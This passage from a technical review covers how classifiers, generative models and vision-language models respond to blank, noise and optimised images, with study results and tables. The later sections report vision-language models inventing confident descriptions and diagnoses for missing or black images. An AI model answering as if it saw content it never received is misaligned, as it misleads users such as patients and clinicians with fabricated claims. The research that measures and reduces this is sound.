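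For example, if exp(αℓ_y) is 1 for the right digit of a clean image and nearly 0 for the others, a confidence of 90% requires η = 0.0125. If exp(αℓ_y) is 10⁻⁶ for one digit of an unrecognisable image and 10⁻¹² for each of the others, ordinary softmax gives the first digit more than 99.99%, while the modified version gives it 10.0%, an even split among the ten digits. Schott and colleagues also tried the modified softmax in ordinary convolutional networks, where it did not help with unrecognisable images. The constant η works only if the scores fall when an image is unlike the training data.

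Schott and colleagues tested their classifier on fooling images by starting from random noise and using gradient ascent to seek a confidence of at least 90% for a chosen digit. An ordinary convolutional network and a robust classifier both gave that much confidence to unrecognisable images. They report that their own model did not confidently label images so far from the data. This result is close to what Nguyen and colleagues had predicted, and it concerns optimised noise, the hardest of the three cases. However, Schott and colleagues show it through example images labelled "1" and give no success rate over many attempts.

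An all-black image might be a harder test than noise. Most of an MNIST image is black, and a thin "1" differs from an all-black image in only a few pixels, so the VAE for that digit could probably reconstruct the all-black image fairly well.

The classifier was 99.0% accurate on clean digits, matching ordinary networks, but its resistance to adversarial examples depended on the type of change made to the image. The table gives its accuracy after the strongest attacks within each limit.

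| Limit on the perturbation | Ordinary network | Robust classifier | One VAE per digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total length 1.5 | 8% | 35% | 80% |
| 12 changed pixels | 19% | 0% | 78% |
| 0.3 for each pixel | 0% | 88% | 8% |

The last row resembles the early Boltzmann machine result, since a small change to every pixel still defeated a classifier built from generative models. A second version, which first turned every pixel fully black or white, kept 77% accuracy under that limit. Schott and colleagues note that attackers cannot compute exact gradients through their model, which may make it look stronger than it is. The model also does not scale well, and a preliminary version for CIFAR-10 was only 54% accurate.

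### Reading a classifier's logits as an energy

An ordinary classifier already contains a formula for p(x), according to Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues (2019), in *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model*. An energy-based model gives each image a number, the energy, and treats images with lower energy as more probable. If f_y(x) is the logit for class y, they define

p(x,y) = exp(f_y(x)) / Z

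and, by summing over the classes,

p(x) = Σ_y exp(f_y(x)) / Z

The constant Z makes the total probability over all images equal to 1. Nobody can calculate it for a realistic network, but it is the same for every image, so the formula still allows comparisons between them. Dividing the first equation by the second gives the ordinary softmax, so the labels do not change. The logarithm of the sum is the energy score from the closed-set view with its sign reversed.

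Cross-entropy training does not determine the overall level of the logits, so the formula gives an ordinary classifier a density that was not fitted to the data. Grathwohl and colleagues therefore trained a network, called JEM, on both terms of ln p(x,y) = ln p(y|x) + ln p(x).

1. Calculate the usual cross-entropy loss on labelled photographs.
2. Take a stored image from earlier in training or, 5% of the time, fresh random noise. Move it towards higher density for 20 gradient steps, adding a little random noise at each step.
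3. Adjust the weights to raise the density of the photographs and lower the density of the images from the second step.

The training thus repeatedly starts from noise, searches for images to which the network assigns too high a density, and lowers that density. ACET, which trained classifiers on optimised noise, worked similarly but lowered the classifier's confidence instead.

JEM reached 92.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 93.6% for the same design with ordinary training, and it could also generate recognisable pictures. Its density, p(x), detected images from outside CIFAR-10 better than Glow's did, with an AUC of 67% against 5% for house numbers and 67% against 55% for CIFAR-100. But JEM's softmax confidence was a better basis for rejecting these images than its density, with AUCs of 89% for house numbers and 87% for CIFAR-100. An ordinary classifier's confidence did better still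 on house numbers, at 93%.

Grathwohl and colleagues also repeated Schott and colleagues' test, optimising noise images until the model gave "car" a probability above 90%. The ordinary classifier reached that level on unstructured noise, and a robust classifier reached it on images that had some structure but still looked unrealistic. JEM's images had visible features of cars. The comparison covers one class and was judged by eye, but it suggests that training on p(x) can change which images get a confident label, even if nobody checks the density afterwards.

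JEM is hard to use because training regularly diverged, and the researchers had to restart it with lower learning rates or more regularisation. Their main density tests used house numbers, CIFAR-100, faces and blends of CIFAR-10 photographs, so they do not show whether JEM, like Glow, assigns high densities to plain images.

### Diffusion models as detectors and classifiers

Diffusion models produce much better pictures than Glow, but *Likelihood-based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2023) reports that image complexity strongly affects their likelihoods too, especially the part that comes from removing small amounts of noise. This makes sense because at low noise levels the model mainly has to restore fine detail, and a smooth image has none. The paper proposes its own complexity-corrected likelihood ratio, which performs comparably to the best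 detectors based on generative models.

Since 2023, researchers have also used diffusion models as classifiers. They add known noise ε to an image, ask the model to predict that noise once for each possible label, and choose the label that gives the smallest error. The method rests on an approximation of the form

ln p(x|y) ≈ C − Σ_t w_t E‖ε − ε̂(x_t, t, y)‖²

where x_t is the image with noise of level t, ε̂ is the predicted noise, the w_t are weights and C is the same for every label. With equally common classes, a softmax over these values gives p(y|x).

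Any error that all the labels share cancels in that softmax, as p(x) does in Bayes' rule. Suppose there are two labels, an image has 3,072 values, and the weighted squared error averages 0.010 per value for one label and 0.012 for the other. The totals differ by about 6.1, so the first label gets a probability of 99.8%. The result would be the same if the errors averaged 1.000 and 1.002. A diffusion classifier could therefore give one label nearly all the probability for a blank image or static, and it would need a separate check on the total error, which again depends on the image's complexity.

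This shows only what is possible with the method. No test of a diffusion classifier on plain or noise images has been found, though one may well exist. In 2025, Li, Kumar and Pathak compared generative classifiers, including a diffusion model, with ordinary ones, but they used natural images and text with misleading cues. Accurately classifying a water bird in front of a forest is not evidence that the model would reject a blank image.

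### How density, samples and rejection come apart

A model can assign high densities to photographs and still produce mostly bad samples. If one model averages 3.464 bits per value on photographs, a second could use the first for 1% of its samples and produce random static the rest of the time. The second model's density for any photograph is at least a hundredth of the first model's, which adds at most 6.6 bits for the whole image, or 0.002 bits per value. Its average is therefore still about 3.466 bits per value, even though 99 of every 100 pictures it produces are static.

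Good samples do not guarantee useful densities. A program that copies random training photographs produces perfect pictures but assigns zero probability to every new one. GANs can produce convincing faces, but Nalisnick and colleagues left them out of their comparison because evaluating a GAN's likelihoods was an open problem.

A classifier can learn to reject unfamiliar images without learning to generate images. Outlier exposure taught ordinary classifiers to do this for many unfamiliar images by spreading their confidence evenly across the classes. Glow could generate good pictures and calculate exact densities, but a rule that rejected low-density images would have accepted blank images first. The table shows which generative approaches were tested on blank or noise images.

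| Approach | Plain images | Unoptimised noise | Noise optimised towards a class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Density from Glow | Higher than photographs | Lower than photographs | No result |
| Density corrected for complexity | Detected | Detected | No result |
| One VAE per digit | No result | No separate result | Unrecognisable images not confidently labelled |
| JEM | No result in the main tests | No result in the main tests | Features of cars appear |
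| Diffusion classifiers | No result found | No result found | No result found |

The detectors that succeed on blank images do not assign labels, and the small classifiers that succeed on optimised noise had no blank canvas in their reported tests. A combined test would start from black, white and grey canvases, search for changes that produce a confident label, and count how many of the resulting images the model still accepts. The search should also be able to target the density or rejection score, because an image optimised only for its label does not test whether that score can be manipulated.

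## What vision-language models say about blank images

A vision-language model takes a picture and a written question and replies in free text. Usually a vision encoder turns the picture into a list of vectors, a small trained layer converts these into the form the language model uses for words, and the language model writes the answer. Unlike an ImageNet classifier, a vision-language model can reply that the picture is black, so it can be used to test the closed-set explanation. If classifiers confidently labeled empty images only because they lack a "none of these" option, a vision-language model should not name objects in blank pictures.

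Researchers have tested vision-language models with black images, noise images and no image at all, without optimising any pixels. A missing image differs from a blank one because the model receives only text, so the vision encoder has nothing to process.

### Missing images

For *Mirage* (2026), Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues wrote 200 open-ended questions about pictures, ten in each of 20 categories, such as "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?" They sent the questions to vision-language models without the pictures. The prompts gave no other instructions and did not mention that anything was missing. GPT-5 checked each answer for any sign of uncertainty or remark about the absent image. Answers with neither counted as "mirages".

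GPT-5, Gemini-3-Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 all produced mirages (descriptions of nonexistent images) more than 60% of the time on average. Gemini-3-Pro gave the number of a Texas licence plate and counted 98 people in a crowd. When asked about the same nonexistent tissue slide, GPT-5 identified kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 identified heart muscle.

The rate depends heavily on the prompt. When Asadi and colleagues added an instruction to base statements on the visual evidence, most models reached 90% to 100%. The companies' chat applications reported the missing picture more often than the same models did through their programming interfaces, but adding the line "Number of attachments: 1" removed most of that advantage. Because that line is false, the higher rates partly measure how readily a model accepts a false statement from the user.

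### Black and noise images

In *To See or To Please*, Hong and Quan (2026) asked nine open-weight models 1,000 questions about photographs. They replaced each photograph with a black image of the same size, and separately with Gaussian noise centred on mid-grey. Another language model judged whether each answer invented content instead of declining to answer.

| Model | Accuracy with the photograph | Invented content, black image | Invented content, noise image |
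|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 75.8% | 1.1% | 0.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 75.1% | 4.7% | 2.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 73.5% | 40.4% | 9.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 72.1% | 45.8% | 67.9% |
| Molmo2-4B | 71.3% | 99.4% | 79.1% |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 69.9% | 45.8% | 57.8% |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 69.0% | 76.6% | 57.5% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 68.1% | 14.2% | 17.6% |
| Pixtral-12B | 66.9% | 91.0% | 52.3% |

The average rate is 47% for black images and 38% for noise, but individual models range from almost never to almost always. All nine models could have written that the image was black. The two Qwen3-VL models nearly always declined to answer, so a free-text model can reliably reject empty images. Molmo2-4B could also have declined but almost never did, so allowing free-text answers does not ensure that a model will reject empty images.

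Hong and Quan write that larger models of the same generation fabricate answers more often. This is true of Llama-3.2, whose fabrication rate on black images rises from 45.8% to 76.4% in a version with 90 billion weights. But overall rates fall with size in both generations of Qwen models. The large improvement came between the two generations, Qwen2.5-VL and Qwen3-VL. Hong and Quan suspect that a change in the later stages of training caused it, though their data cannot separate this from other differences.

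*Detect Before You Leap* (Miah, Haque and colleagues, 2026) covers 14 models, including newer commercial ones such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.8. Each question came with the right picture, an unrelated picture from the same field, an unrelated picture from another field, or a black image. The models answered without the right picture in 57.3% to 75.0% of all cases, where 75% is the maximum because a quarter of the cases had the right picture. These figures pool black and unrelated images, but unrelated pictures made up only half of all cases, so even the model with the lowest rate must have answered at least 29% of the questions about black images.

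*Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) reports a more favourable result. The three frontier models it tested rarely abstained under standard prompts, but they did abstain when the image or text evidence was entirely missing. They had more trouble with degraded or contradictory evidence, which they tried to reconcile. The questions and prompts differ from those in *Mirage*, and results vary so much across prompts and models that no single figure describes how vision-language models respond to an empty image.

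### Multiple choice and the closed set

Many tests do not let the model decline to answer. When Asadi and colleagues ran standard benchmarks without the images, their multiple-choice prompts told the model that it must select exactly one answer. This makes the model act like a classifier. The scores show how much the questions reveal about the answers, but not whether the model would have invented content if it had been free to object.

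Four frontier models kept on average 70% to 80% of their normal accuracy across six benchmarks. This ratio includes lucky guesses. The table shows GPT-5.1's results on three of the benchmarks, which cover microscopy, medicine and college subjects. It also shows the ratio after subtracting the score expected from guessing from both accuracies.

| Benchmark | With images | Without images | Guessing | Share kept | Share kept above guessing |
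|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA | 61.5% | 43.8% | 20% | 71% | 57% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | 65.5% | 43.9% | 20% | 67% | 52% |
| MMMU-Pro | 76.0% | 47.9% | 25% | 63% | 45% |

The model therefore keeps about half of its advantage over guessing when it gets no image. Asadi and colleagues also state that, for every model and benchmark, the accuracy without images exceeded the gain from adding them. Their own counts for Gemini-3-Pro on MicroVQA don't fit this, since it answered 32.1% of the questions correctly without images and 68.8% with them, a gain of 36.7 points.

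Models can also answer some yes-or-no questions with little of the image. *Seeing without Looking* (2026) reports that two models lost only about 3% accuracy on questions about whether an object was present when researchers randomly deleted 75% of the image data passed to the language model. The remaining quarter may have been enough to answer the questions, as a random sample of pixels often was in Carter and colleagues' experiments.

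*Some Modalities are More Equal Than Others* (2025) offers a more direct test of the closed-set explanation. It blacked out the frames of videos, asked what the visual content showed, and included "None of the above" among the choices. Gemini-2.0-Flash chose that correct answer only 3.04% of the time, so offering the option changed very little. However, the videos kept their sound, so the model may have answered from the audio, and it is an old model by now. After the researchers trained a Qwen model to tell matching sound and pictures from mismatched ones, it did choose "None of the above" for black frames.

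The required answer format may discourage models from objecting, even when the prompt does not forbid objections. *Learning to See Before Seeing* (2025) includes an example in which the prompt asks which of four things is visible in an image and requests a single phrase, but no image is supplied. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose a purple and white striped wall, while GPT-5 and Gemma 3 chose a person's arm. One Qwen model answered "Red and white striped wall", which was not among the choices. These answers illustrate the behavior but do not measure how often it occurs.

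### How the question can supply the answer

Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, trace the invented answers to the training loss. Let Q be the question, V the image and A the answer. They compare the best possible model with the best model that ignores the image:

L(ignores image) − L(best) = H(A|Q) − H(A|Q,V) = I(A;V|Q)

H is the average uncertainty about the answer, and I is the information the image adds once the question is known. When the question nearly determines the answer, I is small, and a model that ignores the image can predict the answer almost as well as one that uses it.

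When the wording of a question predicts the answer well, cross-entropy training does little to make a vision-language model use the image. It likewise did little to make classifiers learn a second cue once the first one worked. If the image always determines which of two answers is right and the question leaves them equally likely, ignoring the image adds ln 2, or 0.69, to the average loss. If the wording makes one answer 90% likely, ignoring the image adds 0.33, and at 99% it adds 0.06.

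The loss also says nothing about blank images if the training data contain none. Ahmed and colleagues suggest that the model then answers as if it had filled in a likely picture:

p(a|q, no image) = ∫ p(a|q,v) p̂(v|q) dv

where p̂(v|q) is how likely each picture v is to accompany the question q. Pictures that accompany "What breed is the dog?" nearly all contain dogs, so the result is a common breed. The equation is an assumption about what models do with an input that training never covered, and the loss itself does not imply it.

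The assumption fits one result in *Mirage*. Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini-3-Pro to diagnose five kinds of medical image, 200 times each, without providing any images. "Normal" and "no diagnosis" were among the most common single answers, but diseases were more common in total. Pictures of disease may be overrepresented in the training data because people have more reason to publish and ask about them.

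Asadi and colleagues also trained a language model that had no vision encoder, using 100,000 questions from a chest X-ray benchmark with the images removed. On held-out questions, this model beat every frontier vision-language model they compared it with and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. Since the model saw no images, the benchmark's text must contain enough regularities to produce high scores. Frontier models may rely on these regularities less, since this model was trained on the benchmark's own questions.

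With images removed, GPT-5.1 was less accurate on three benchmarks when the prompt said the image was missing and asked for a best guess than when the prompt didn't mention it. On MMMU-Pro, it did better without the added instruction in 23 of 30 subjects, worse in five and equally well in two. Asadi and colleagues infer that a model uses additional hidden patterns when it answers as though an image were there. However, the added instruction also asked for a reason, so the wording could have caused part of the drop.

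### Whether the model detects that the image is blank

A vision encoder might instead incorrectly encode the black image as something else, and the language model might then accurately describe what was encoded. Hong and Quan tested this in two ways.

They first trained a simple linear classifier on the models' internal activity to tell black images from photographs. At its best layer, the classifier was at least 99% accurate for every model, including Molmo2-4B, which almost always invented content. Black images are easy to tell from photographs, so this shows only that the information reaches the language model, not that the model uses it to answer.

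The other test measured how much the black image raised the probability of sentences such as "The image is completely black." If S is the average log-probability per word piece of a sentence a, the measure is

max over a of [S(a | black image, question) − S(a | photograph, question)]

Hong and Quan counted a model as having registered the blank image if this measure exceeded 1.5, which corresponds to an increase of about 4.5 times per word piece. They then checked whether replacing the photograph changed the probabilities of the words in the answer, and whether the model invented content.

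- In 5.6% of cases, the blank did not register by this measure.
- In 18.6%, it registered but the word probabilities changed little.
- In 28.1%, it registered and the probabilities changed, but the model still invented content.
- In 47.8%, it registered, the probabilities changed and the model declined.

Failure to detect the blank image therefore explains few of the invented answers. Molmo2-4B accounts for 86% of the cases in the first group. The boundary between the two middle groups is less certain. When its threshold varies between 0.5 and 2.0, the 28.1% figure varies between 35.8% and 14.7%.

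Earlier versions of the paper gave 75.9% for the third group, using a likelihood test that counted many explicit refusals as inventions. Hong and Quan have withdrawn the claim that inventions dominate. In a small check of the corrected group, human readers found that 20 of 25 answers were direct and did not indicate that the image was blank. *Out of Sight, Not Out of Clues* (2026) describes a similar finding from another team's tests on synthetic physics videos, where models encoded the need to abstain but did not express it.

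Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) propose in *Mirage Probes* that models invent answers either directly from patterns in the text or by building a "spurious image" internally and answering from that. To measure the first, they calculated how much the question changes the log-probability of the correct answer compared with the bare prompt "What is the answer?" For the model Ovis2.5-2B, the average change was 1.20 on MMMU-Pro, a roughly 3.3-fold increase in probability, but −0.41 on the radiology benchmark VQA-RAD, meaning the questions made the correct answer less likely on average. Models still answered the radiology questions as if they had an image.

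This suggests that a model can invent a wrong answer from text alone, as well as use shortcuts in the text to reach the correct one. Ben-Levi and colleagues predicted which answers were mirage-like from internal activity, with up to 98% accuracy when they used the difference between runs with and without the image. They had defined "mirage-like" by comparing answers from the same two conditions, so part of that accuracy may result from the definition. They call the two mechanisms a hypothesis and leave causal tests to later work.

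### Questions that presuppose content

The question "What breed is the dog?" presupposes that the picture contains a dog, while "What do you see?" allows the answer "nothing". No study found for this report asks the same models both kinds of question about the same blank images. Most of the published examples from *Mirage* presuppose some content, such as a request for "the license plate number shown", so its rate of over 60% should not be assumed to apply to open questions. Its medical prompts asked for a description, but they also named the type of image and described it as attached.

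In Hong and Quan's tests with black images, models invented content for 43.8% of questions about whether an object was present, 46.4% of questions about how many there were, and 48.7% of questions about positions. A counting question usually presupposes the object more strongly than a yes-or-no question, but the difference in rates is small. The comparison is also rough because "no" can be a true answer about a black image. Hong and Quan acknowledge that some questions can be legitimately answered from prior knowledge, but their method still counts those answers against the model.

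*Unveiling the Response of Large Vision-Language Models to Visually Absent Tokens* (2025) offers more direct evidence that a question's wording can lead models to invent content. It found that models often treat words in the question as though the image supported them, even when it does not. Some internal units responded differently to these unsupported words. Using those units to detect the words and then replacing them reduced invented content in both yes-or-no and open-ended answers. This suggests that the wording is a cause, though the study concerns absent objects in general, not only blank images.

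### Training models to decline

Ahmed and colleagues tested their explanation by adding the cases that ordinary training leaves out. They paired each training question in turn with its correct image, a black image, an unrelated image from the same field and an unrelated image from another field, and trained the models to decline to answer in the last three cases. Before this training, models gave unsupported answers to 45.0% to 88.2% of the invalid inputs. Afterwards, they did so for 2.9% to 18.1%, and no longer gave unsupported answers for black images.

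Training the models to distinguish correct images from incorrect ones, without examples of declining, barely changed the rate. General refusal training did not produce the improvement either. These results support a qualified closed-set view, in which a model needs both a way to reject an image and examples of when to do so. Training with such examples can also make a model wrongly decline to answer about valid images. Over four training runs of one model, the share of valid images it declined ranged from 3.5% to 25.0%.

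The black test images were the same kind as the black images used in training, so the result does not show that the models would reject white images, noise or optimised images. Hein and colleagues' CEDA networks, for example, rejected ordinary noise but usually not optimised noise.

Hong and Quan trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B to prefer the answers it gave with a photograph over those it gave with a black image, but the rate at which it invented content on black images rose from 45.8% to 99.7%. They had chosen the training cases with the faulty likelihood test. In their main data, about two-thirds of the cases that this test flagged for the model were actually refusals. If the training cases were similar, the training mostly taught the model not to refuse.

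### Comparison with a classifier's label

No search produced these images, so the closest classifier results are those for plain colours rather than SPOOF's dotted canvases. An image optimised for CLIP can mislead the part of a system that processes pictures. With a plain black image, the answer depends mostly on the question, so the same image can yield a dog breed or a diagnosis. A classifier receives only pixels, so any preference for one label on a blank image must come from its weights and the colour of the canvas.

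In the tests of missing images, "confident" also describes the wording of an answer, whereas for a classifier it refers to a softmax probability. Gemini-3-Pro gave many different diagnoses in 200 answers to the same medical prompt, so its probability for any one diagnosis could be low even when an answer expressed no doubt. Asking the same question several times can expose such invented answers, but this would not help with a classifier that gives a blank image the same label each time.
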